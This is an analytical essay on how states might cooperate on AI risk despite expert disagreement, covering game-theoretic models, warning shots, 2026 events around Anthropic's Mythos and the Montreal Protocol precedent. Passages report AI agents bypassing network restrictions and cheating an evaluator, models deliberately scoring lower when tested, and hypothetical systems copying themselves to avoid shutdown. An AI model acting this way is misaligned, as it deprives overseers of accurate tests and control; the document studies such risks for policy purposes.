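The experiments suggest that some expert disagreements about AI matter much less than others. Experts disagree about impact when they dispute whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it. A government could leave that question open if the harm from even the smaller disaster would far outweigh the cost of the precautions. Experts disagree about the threshold when they dispute whether the next generation of systems could cause such a disaster or only systems decades away could. In the game, uncertainty about the threshold gives each player a reason to leave the expensive precautions to others.

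On this measure AI looks harder than climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg could cite a wide range for the tipping point of the polar ice sheets, 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. AI researchers have no agreed unit for how close a system is to being dangerous, and computing power is a poor substitute, as Panda pointed out. Some people also expect the harm from AI to grow gradually, with no threshold. If they are right, states are in an ordinary prisoners' dilemma, and fear of a sudden catastrophe can't make them cooperate.

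The game also leaves out conflicting beliefs, which governments dealing with AI may hold. Its players were uncertain, but they all had the same information and trusted the wheel. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips, but one player doubts that anyone will really lose €15 if the group falls short. Since a fair share costs €5.25, that player should pay only if the chance that the loss is real exceeds 35% (5.25 ÷ 15).

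The group can still succeed with one sceptic. The other nine could buy about 17 chips each, at a net cost of less than €7, and still find it worthwhile to avoid the loss. Eight believers could also reach 150 by buying about 19 chips each, but seven could not, because the limit of 20 chips each allows only 140. The group can therefore succeed with two sceptics but not three, which gives a player who believes in the danger a reason to pretend to be one of the two.

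The game also offers no prize for racing ahead. A player who buys no chips saves money but gains no power over the others, whereas a state that keeps developing AI while its rivals hold back might win a lasting military or economic lead. With a known threshold of 150 chips, a player who defects ends up €9.75 worse off. If defectors won a prize worth more than that and kept it after the catastrophe, defection would be worthwhile, and cooperation would collapse even though everyone knew the threshold. But a leader who expected to lose control of the winning system would see no prize in it, so experts who disagree about whether AI can be controlled also disagree about whether racing offers a prize.

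Finally, the ten players were identical, while only a few states can build the most advanced AI. An agreement may be easier to reach because fewer governments have to be persuaded, but any one of them can wreck it.

States can change each other's incentives by penalizing those that stay outside a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg gave the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, a player who shirks while the others buy all 20 of their chips gains at most €8, so a fine of €9 would make buying all 20 the best choice. The fine works however uncertain the threshold is. But someone has to detect the shirking and be willing to impose the fine, and a state that thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to do either.

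### How far the most sceptical party will go

Rival beliefs set a limit on what states will accept, and a simple calculation shows how. It assumes that a government weighs average gains and losses. Such a government should prefer a measure to nothing if

p > C / L

Here p is a government's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, C is what the measure would cost that government, and L is the loss the measure would prevent for it if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. The break-even probability is C ÷ L. Governments that disagree on p can all have reason to cooperate, as long as each one's estimate is above its own break-even probability.

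In this hypothetical example, three large states each value avoiding an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion. A proposed measure would remove a tenth of the danger, so L is $10 trillion. The first state accepts the estimate of the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, the second accepts the median estimate from the 2023 survey, and the third accepts the sceptics' estimate. These estimates answered somewhat different questions, so they only illustrate how far apart the states might be.

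| Probability the state believes | Most it would pay | Accepts a cost of $100 billion? | Accepts a cost of $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | $500 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.12% | $12 billion | No | Yes |

If the measure costs each state $100 billion, the break-even probability is 1%, and the third state refuses. If it costs each state $10 billion, the break-even probability is 0.1%, and all three accept, although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. If the measure works only when all three states join, it can cost no more than the most sceptical state is willing to pay.

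This holds only because the three states have the same costs and the same amount to lose. A government that takes the danger very seriously can be the obstacle if its own companies would bear most of the burden. The limit also applies only to states whose participation is necessary. China and France stayed out of the test ban, but the other three powers could still prevent most of the fallout.

The believers could also pay the sceptic to join. The third state expects the expensive measure to bring it $12 billion in benefits and cost it $100 billion, a net loss of $88 billion. The first state expects a net gain of $1.9 trillion, so it could pay the third state $90 billion and both would still expect to gain. But if such payments are available, every government has a reason to exaggerate its scepticism.

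The test ban's negotiators kept C low by allowing underground tests. A ban on all tests would have had a much higher break-even point for anyone who thought new warheads were essential.

The calculation needs a probability, and a person's estimate can change enormously with the wording of the question. This matters only if a government's estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. The calculation also compares having an agreement with having none, but a state's preferred outcome may be that everyone else keeps the agreement while it does not. A state that passes the break-even test will sign, but it may still cheat unless the threshold or a penalty gives it a reason not to.

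### When ignorance makes bargaining easier

Some uncertainty helps negotiators. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1991) took up the "veil of uncertainty", an idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. He described the veil as whatever makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time. He contrasted it with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their position in society. Negotiators behind Young's veil know who they are and what they want today, but can't tell who will gain from the rules later.

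Suppose one of two states will eventually gain 10 from a treaty and the other will lose 4. If both know which state will lose, that state refuses to sign. If each thinks it is equally likely to gain or lose, each expects to gain 3 on average (half of 10 minus half of 4), and both sign. They are also more likely to agree on fair rules, since unfair ones might hurt either of them. This fits Young's account of bargaining in *The politics of international regime formation*, which concerns states trying to agree on shared institutions for natural resources and the environment. Such rules can last for decades, and the longer they last, the harder it is to foresee who will benefit.

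Economists who model treaties have asked whether countries should learn more about a danger before they negotiate, and their models give different answers. In some, learning does harm because countries that discover they have little to lose drop out. In others, it helps. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be harmless or to do 20 units of harm to each of two states, and restraint would require each to give up 12 units. Each state's expected loss from the danger is only 10, so they do nothing. If research showed the danger to be real, both would have reason to give up 12 to avoid losing 20. Whether learning helps depends largely on whether countries find out that a shared danger is real, which gives them all the same reason to act, or who will suffer from it, which divides them.

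Governments know roughly whose AI companies lead, so a freeze on development tomorrow would have obvious winners. The winners over twenty years are much harder to predict, given how badly most forecasters have misjudged even 18 months of progress. Because of that uncertainty, states have a better chance of agreeing on general rules that would bind whoever is ahead at the time than on limits based on today's rankings.

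Disagreement about a treaty's effects can also help states cooperate. McNamara thought the test ban would prolong America's lead, while the Soviets presumably had another reason for signing. Two governments can agree to a treaty more easily if each expects to come out ahead than if both expect the same one to lose.

### What experts supply to governments

In all these calculations, governments already know what they want and what might threaten it. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, argued that governments often don't know this on technical subjects, and that experts help them work it out. He called a network of such experts an epistemic community, whose members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. Adler's history of the network behind the ABM Treaty appeared in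 the same issue.

According to Haas, officials turn to these networks when they are uncertain, often after a shock. The experts can explain causes and the likely results of different actions, show how one problem affects others, help a state identify its interests, and draft policies. Their influence spreads when colleagues in several countries share beliefs and advise their own governments at the same time. The governments then enter talks with a similar understanding of the problem, which makes their policies more likely to converge.

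Haas wrote that governments need information about how a physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it, not guesses about "the probability of discrete events occurring". A p(doom) is such a guess, so it is not what the theory calls for experts to provide. Haas also warned that leaders may use statistics to justify a policy of waiting and watching. Leaders could easily use the widely scattered estimates of p(doom) this way.

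Shared beliefs distinguish an epistemic community from a lobby. In Haas's scheme, members of an epistemic community agree on both causes and policy, and would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their view of the causes. Members of an interest group or a social movement may want the same things without agreeing on causes, and the reverse may be true of a profession. The coalition behind the 2023 statement on AI risk is more like a movement. Some smaller groups within it, such as researchers who expect advanced systems to resist being shut down, come closer to Haas's definition, but rival experts dispute their view of the causes.

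Haas expected politics to decide the matter more than technical merit when experts are split into factions and the evidence is ambiguous. Agreement is still possible if one faction wins over the key officials, as the American arms controllers did before 1972 despite well-qualified opponents. That faction's success depends on access to power as well as evidence, and a change of government can end it. If rival factions advise rival governments, their advice may drive those governments further apart.

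Consensus doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Haas cited negotiations over international commodity agreements that collapsed once the parties knew more and concluded that they had nothing to gain jointly. He also cautioned that a community of experts may agree on something that isn't true. If a panel of AI experts did so, governments could end up cooperating on the basis of a mistake.

Haas thought that states need some agreement on "the nature and scope of the problem" before they can act together, which is less than agreement on its size. By 1963 nobody disputed that nuclear tests in the air spread radioactive debris across borders, or that the debris would stop accumulating if the tests stopped, and governments could act on that while scientists argued about the number of deaths. AI experts have no such common ground on whether advanced systems will develop goals of their own, because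 they dispute the mechanism itself. They agree more about what existing systems can do. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and one who puts it at 0.12% can both accept that AI agents can break into computer networks, since OpenAI's agents have already done it.

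## Would an AI disaster settle the dispute about the danger?

People in AI policy use the term "warning shot" for an AI accident, attack or demonstration that falls short of a global catastrophe but makes one look much more plausible. Such an event may push the two sides' estimates of the danger further apart, even when both sides interpret it the same way. Many people in the field hope that a large enough warning shot would instead bring experts to agree about the danger as a whole, much as the Hugging Face breach showed them what AI agents can already do.

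### How two people learn from one accident

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 20%. An AI system then causes a serious accident, which both consider ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 1% and the colleague's to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

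In the table's second row, investigators think there is only a one-in-five chance that AI caused the accident, and an accident with another cause would not change either estimate. In the third row, the sceptic accepts that AI caused the accident but thinks it has no bearing on the risk of a catastrophe.

| How they read the accident | Sceptic (0.1% before) | Colleague (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
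| Both think it ten times likelier if the danger is real | 1% | 71% |
| The same, with a one-in-five chance that AI caused it | 0.3% | 30% |
| Only the colleague thinks it bears on the danger | 0.1% | 71% |

An accident can make a treaty easier to reach even if it widens the gap between the two estimates. In the example of the three states, the measure could cost no more than the most sceptical state would pay. The accident in the first row would raise that limit from $10 billion to $100 billion. In the third row, the limit stays at $10 billion no matter how alarmed the colleague becomes.

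### What makes an accident informative

An AI accident can change the views of two people who disagree about the danger only if both know what caused it, understand how it relates to the risk of a catastrophe, and can examine the evidence themselves.

When a nuclear weapon explodes, the cause of the damage is seldom in doubt. Very little else releases so much energy so quickly, and the debris contains radioactive elements that ordinary explosives can't produce. Identifying a distant explosion may still require instruments and some trust in the people who read them, as Truman's doubts about the Soviet test of 1949 show. An AI failure may leave no evidence as distinctive as radioactive debris. If a power grid goes down after an AI system has changed its settings, the cause might be the system, the engineer who gave it access, an intruder who misled it, or a worn-out part that would have failed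 that day anyway.

The link to a larger danger was also plain in the nuclear case, since the larger danger was more explosions of the same kind. People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly fear a system that pursues its own goals and resists being stopped. If a trading program lost $100 billion through a coding error, the disaster would provide little evidence about that danger. An AI caught secretly copying itself to an outside server could be important evidence even if it harmed nobody.

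Much of the evidence about an AI failure sits in the developer's private records. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests rules for deciding which incidents deserve an international response, using ten cases and varying facts such as whether the developer's data is available. In one case, a near miss with a weapon of mass destruction, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another, a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, seeded propaganda into the data used to train chatbots. Outsiders can sometimes investigate without the AI companies' records, as intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors did when they uncovered this network.

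### How likely is a first disaster?

Forecasters mostly expect a serious AI accident or attack within a few decades. In a June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035.

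Superforecasters gave the higher figure, even though in the 2022 tournament they thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the AI experts did. These two views are consistent, because someone can expect AI to cause accidents, as aircraft and chemical plants do, and see no reason why the accidents should grow into a catastrophe.

For such a person the disaster would hardly be news. Bayes' rule puts a ceiling on how far an event can raise anyone's estimate:

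P(danger | event) ≤ P(danger) / P(event)

A forecaster who gave an AI disaster a 70% chance can multiply their estimate of the danger by at most 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) if it happens. An estimate of 0.1% would rise to 0.14% at most. So the mere fact that it happened would settle very little among people who expected it. Its details might settle more, for instance if it came very early or if the system had hidden what it was doing.

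The likely kinds of disaster wouldn't help settle the dispute either, because a sceptic could blame nearly all of them on poor engineering or malicious people. Forecasters most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They less often expected transport accidents and deliberate attacks by people using AI.

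The forecasters also disagreed about what would follow. Some thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was unlikely because smaller disasters would bring protective rules first. Both optimists and pessimists accepted that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt, so this hope depends heavily on the time between the first disaster and the next. Governments would have time to write and enforce rules if the gap were fifteen years, but probably not if it were fifteen months.

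### A model too dangerous to release

In 2026 governments had several chances to react to alarming events that killed nobody. The first big surprise came on 7 April, when the AI company Anthropic announced that it would withhold its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their own software first, and it added about 150 more in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

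Outside specialists soon agreed that the advance was real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up over its predecessors. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known flaws.

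They disagreed about how much better the model was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but they had begun to spend far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a code library that people had already searched very thoroughly, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws.

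This dispute is much narrower than the one over p(doom). Anyone with access could run the model, count the flaws and compare results, and within two months the argument was about only one of two skills. None of it was relevant to whether AI would develop goals of its own.

After a company acted, finance officials quickly followed. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said at the International Monetary Fund's April meetings, "If it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad," according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026). That same week, officials from the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed the need for an international framework to govern AI, as PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reported. Their communiqué of 19 May was more modest. The G7 (2026) ministers and central bankers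 did not ask anyone to restrict anything, but noted that an existing group of cyber experts was doing extra work to map the risks and opportunities and, where appropriate, share information.

Access caused more friction. The allies agreed that the model was dangerous, and the danger gave each of them a reason to want it. Euro-area finance ministers wanted it so that their banks could defend themselves, but Washington had so far refused, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

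On 8 May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the worry over Mythos was a reason for the United States and China to open a dialogue on AI risk. The following week, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start one, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman whose remarks appear in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The timing suggests that Mythos helped, but the spokesman gave only general reasons, such as the two countries' standing as major AI powers.

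### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department took the strongest government action of the year. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

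Both sides accepted that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but they disagreed about whether this release was unsafe. Anthropic believed officials had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they had given the company only verbal evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor, and wrote that other public models could find them too. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised a different concern, writing to the company that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Outsiders could not judge which side was right because the government had published no test they could repeat.

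This was a national measure, and Lawfare noted that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lutnick soon restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, and the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Some of its effects lasted longer. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, linked the April announcement to an executive order in June and then to what it called de facto licensing of the most powerful American models.

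The order came two days after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed. The median expert there had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order was not such a restriction, because the models had already been released. It still shows how quickly one government can act on a danger that experts dispute when it needs nobody else's consent. It also shows what such a government may choose to protect, since it divided users by nationality. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described its message to other countries as a warning not to build their future on American AI.

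### Outages that looked like an attack

From 12 to 17 November, Americans went through what felt like the AI disaster that forecasters had described. Something important failed every weekday. Microsoft's email stopped working for many companies, banks had trouble, the National Security Agency lost part of its network for a time, and on 13 November a fault at the aviation authority caused the longest nationwide halt to flights since the attacks of September 2001.

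People blamed the outages on everything from foreign hackers to "unchecked AI" (Kitson, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, 2026). Officials found no evidence of either. The top US intelligence official said the failures were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). Trump said, "It's fine". Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, thought the pattern needed more explanation than that (The Straits Times, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*, 2026).

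AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Organizations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage. Whether that counts as harm caused by AI depends partly on the definition, since AI found the flaws, but the flaws had been there for years and people chose to rush the repairs.

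The episode drew a great deal of attention to AI, but people learned almost nothing about AI from it. The response was also national, and consisted mostly of officials denying an attack and legislators asking for answers. If the failures had killed 50 people, the Forecasting Research Institute would have had difficulty deciding whether they counted as the disaster it had described.

### Findings about encryption

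A much better kind of evidence came two weeks later, on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice codes. The fourth gives a method for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems far faster than anyone had expected. A computer had checked the proofs line by line.

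Experts agreed within days on what this meant. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers explained why the method does not break the two main American standards. The panel expected the method to improve, and advised everyone to continue moving to the new codes. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards. The field reacted much as weapons scientists did to a nuclear test, because the cause was certain and anyone with the training could read the proofs.

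A second set of findings, about weaknesses in codes already in use, remained secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered these weaknesses and told the US government about them. That week American officials urged a faster switch to new codes, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed these discoveries were separate from the published papers. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down because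 nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

So the dispute had moved from the facts to what to do about them. British and American agencies made statements in the same week, each for its own government. The secrecy also points to a problem that better science won't solve, which is that governments may have good reason to hide some of the most convincing evidence that AI is dangerous, above all from the rivals they would need to convince. For example, publishing a new way to break codes would let experts check it but would also let criminals use it.

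### Would a warning bring states together?

People who expect a warning to help can point to Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping after it. No one disputed the cause, the harm had crossed borders, and the IAEA already had the staff to draft a treaty and the standing to bring both blocs together.

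Some researchers are trying to lay similar groundwork for AI. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presents a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the possibility of staging controlled demonstrations as warnings. A staged demonstration would have a known cause and evidence that both sides could inspect, which real accidents often lack. But sceptics might reply that the organizers had arranged the result.

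The pessimists expect people to explain a warning away or respond to it badly. *Will there be warning shots?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses COVID-19 as an example. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about lax laboratory safety, and when a pandemic came, most people agreed that governments handled it poorly but disagreed about what they got wrong. People dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so even millions of deaths did not settle the argument about laboratory safety.

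A more worrying possibility is that states understand the warning perfectly and race anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each choose when to deploy a very powerful AI. A simplified version shows the idea. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 50 and the other gets nothing, but the system may cause a catastrophe that costs each of them 400, whoever built it. One state's average result is then:

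| Who deploys first | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| This state | +30 | −30 |
| Its rival | −20 | −80 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

A state that is sure its rival will deploy does better by deploying first, and the advantage is 50 in both columns. The loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever triggers it, so it doesn't affect this advantage. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, both states expect to lose and still race. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A warning shot would therefore not slow the race, because it would change the states' view of the risk but not the advantage of deploying first.

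The bottom row is the weak point of this argument. If a state trusts its rival to wait, deploying gains it 30 at a 5% risk but loses it 30 at a 20% risk. The break-even risk is 12.5% (50 ÷ 400). A warning that raised both states' estimates from 5% to 20% would therefore make a mutual promise to wait worth keeping. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar result for states that have not yet begun to race, and replies that this race is already under way. The two models differ mainly in whether either side would believe the promise. A state whose estimate rose only from 0.1% to 1% would still be far below 12.5% and would deploy anyway, so one sceptical power could spoil the arrangement even after a real warning.

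The model also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If second place were worth having, going first would matter less, so fear of the catastrophe would have more influence.

The actions of governments and companies in 2026 give both camps some support. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it described the model's abilities as another reason why America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. Trump had delayed an order on reporting new models because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Tan's model predicts these reactions. Yet the United States and China also agreed to talk, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised them to limit the talks to exchanging technical practices, well short of arms control.

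A disaster with thousands of deaths might change more than any of this did. Chernobyl suggests that governments would first agree to warn and help one another. The 1986 conventions required them to give warnings and set up ways to help, but left each country free to run its reactors as it liked. Experts still argue about how many cancers the accident caused, largely because they disagree about the effects of small doses of radiation, as Lewis and his critics did in 1957. Governments didn't need to settle that number to see that Moscow should have told Sweden about the accident.

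## What could states sign while experts still disagree?

A year after the Chernobyl conventions, governments went further. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable family of chemicals, while scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the hole in the ozone layer. AI negotiators could borrow several of the methods that made this agreement possible, though the ozone problem was easier in some ways.

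### How governments agreed to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984.

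So the danger seemed to be shrinking when diplomats met in Vienna in March 1985. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs. Its parties promised to do research, monitor the ozone layer and share their data, and they agreed on a procedure for adding binding rules later. That May, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, others a change in the winds that brought up ozone-poor air from below, and others nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity.

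Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. On the same day, a research aircraft from southern Chile flew into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where a chlorine compound rose. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible for the hole. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced within weeks that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996.

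### What made it possible to sign early

Starting with a framework treaty let governments that could not yet agree on limits agree to gather evidence. When the ozone hole appeared, they already had a forum and a procedure, and they agreed on a treaty with limits only two and a half years after the first treaty.

The first limits required countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% and eventually by 50%. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop the gases building up. A common CFC survives in the air for about a century, so only about 1% of it disappears each year. The EPA's figure implies that the world was emitting between six and seven times as much as the air was losing (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7), so halving emissions would still leave them at more than three times the rate of removal. The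 1987 cuts were therefore too small if the worried scientists were right, but modest enough for a government that doubted those scientists to accept.

The protocol also required expert panels to review the science, the effects and the available technology at least every four years, and governments would then reconsider the limits. This let optimists and pessimists sign the same text, since both could expect the next review to support their view.

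Tightening the limits was easier than negotiating a new treaty. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption could change the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change bound everyone. Adding a new chemical required an amendment that each country had to ratify. A sceptical government therefore risked being outvoted later only on chemicals it had already agreed to restrict.

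### Was ozone an easy case?

Critics of the precedent point out that few companies made CFCs and that substitutes were within reach. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply, and in 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty was also a bargain by the EPA's 1988 estimate, which put its cost to Americans at about $21 billion and its benefits to them at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, an official should have signed if they gave Molina and Rowland more than about a 0.6% chance of being right (21 ÷ 3,600).

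The number of companies is a weak objection for AI, since a handful of firms build the most advanced systems and most of them depend on chips from Nvidia. The lack of a substitute is a stronger objection. A manufacturer could change the coolant and sell the same refrigerator, but a country that gives up more capable AI also gives up the medical research, software and military advantages it hoped to gain. DuPont also had candidate chemicals to test, while researchers have no proven way to make a very capable AI safe.

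Still, the substitutes had yet to be fully developed. DuPont had dropped most of its research on them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Rules on AI might similarly push companies to spend more on safety research, though that research would be less certain to succeed.

The objection applies mainly to deep cuts. Governments can set up a framework, share data or schedule reviews without a substitute for AI. But they would need to hold the reviews far more often than every four years, because the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in nine months.

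### What each measure would require

Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed measures for AI that require very different amounts of agreement about the danger.

| Measure | What the parties must agree on | What they must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and incident notification | Some AI failures can cross borders | Whether a government kept quiet about a serious incident |
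| Shared testing | Certain abilities are worth measuring | Whether testers had the real model and it showed its full ability |
| Limits on narrow uses | One particular use is unacceptable | How armed forces or companies use their software |
| Thresholds that trigger later duties | What evidence would justify action | The computing power used in training, and the test results |
| A halt to the most advanced development | The danger may justify giving up large benefits | Where the chips are, what they are running and what researchers are working on |

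A hotline makes sense even to someone who considers AI an ordinary tool, because they would still want to know if another country's AI agents were running uncontrolled in the banking system. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban.

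The main difficulty is that a government can't warn others about an incident unless someone reports it. According to the panel, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of two companies' systems between May and July 2026. If the United States had already promised to alert China to such events, it would have depended on OpenAI to report them. Governments also distrust one another. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that some experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology.

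Shared testing can mean exchanging methods or giving foreigners access to a model. Exchanging methods requires little trust, and scientists already agree on much of what they need to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure evaluation facilities and the assessment of loss-of-control risk. A network of government AI institutes has compared testing methods since 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China.

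Access to the models themselves is much harder to arrange, since companies want to protect trade secrets and the results may reveal how to misuse a system. Even honest testers could get the wrong answer, because a model, unlike a bomb, can behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly recognize tests, and that some have deliberately scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their use.

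States can agree to limit one use of AI without agreeing about its other dangers. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi declared that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can inspect another country's command system to confirm this, but leaders have good reason to keep the promise because a machine that started a war by mistake would endanger their own country too. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain because an army might gain by cheating, and cheating would be hard to detect when the same drone can fly with or without a person choosing its targets. Russia has voted against UN resolutions calling for talks on such weapons.

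### Promising now to act later

Governments that can't agree on how dangerous AI is may still agree on what they would do if certain evidence appeared. The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety: Review and Recommendations for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty* proposes a treaty that would require audits of any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes could pause the work if they judged the risk unacceptable. The threshold only selects models for closer review, because computing power is a weak indicator of danger.

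The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration illustrate why such a promise might be easier to obtain. A finding by METR that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown would have raised their median estimate to about 1%. In the example of the three states, a sceptical government would pay at most $12 billion for the proposed measure, but at an estimate of 1% the measure would be worth $100 billion to it ($10 trillion × 1%). It could therefore refuse to spend $100 billion today and still promise to spend it if METR made the finding. It would also expect never to have to spend the money, since the sceptics gave that finding only a 1% chance.

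A government that regretted its promise could dispute the test result, so the treaty would have to name in advance who decides. The trigger would also fail if models hid their abilities or if the first clear evidence was a catastrophe.

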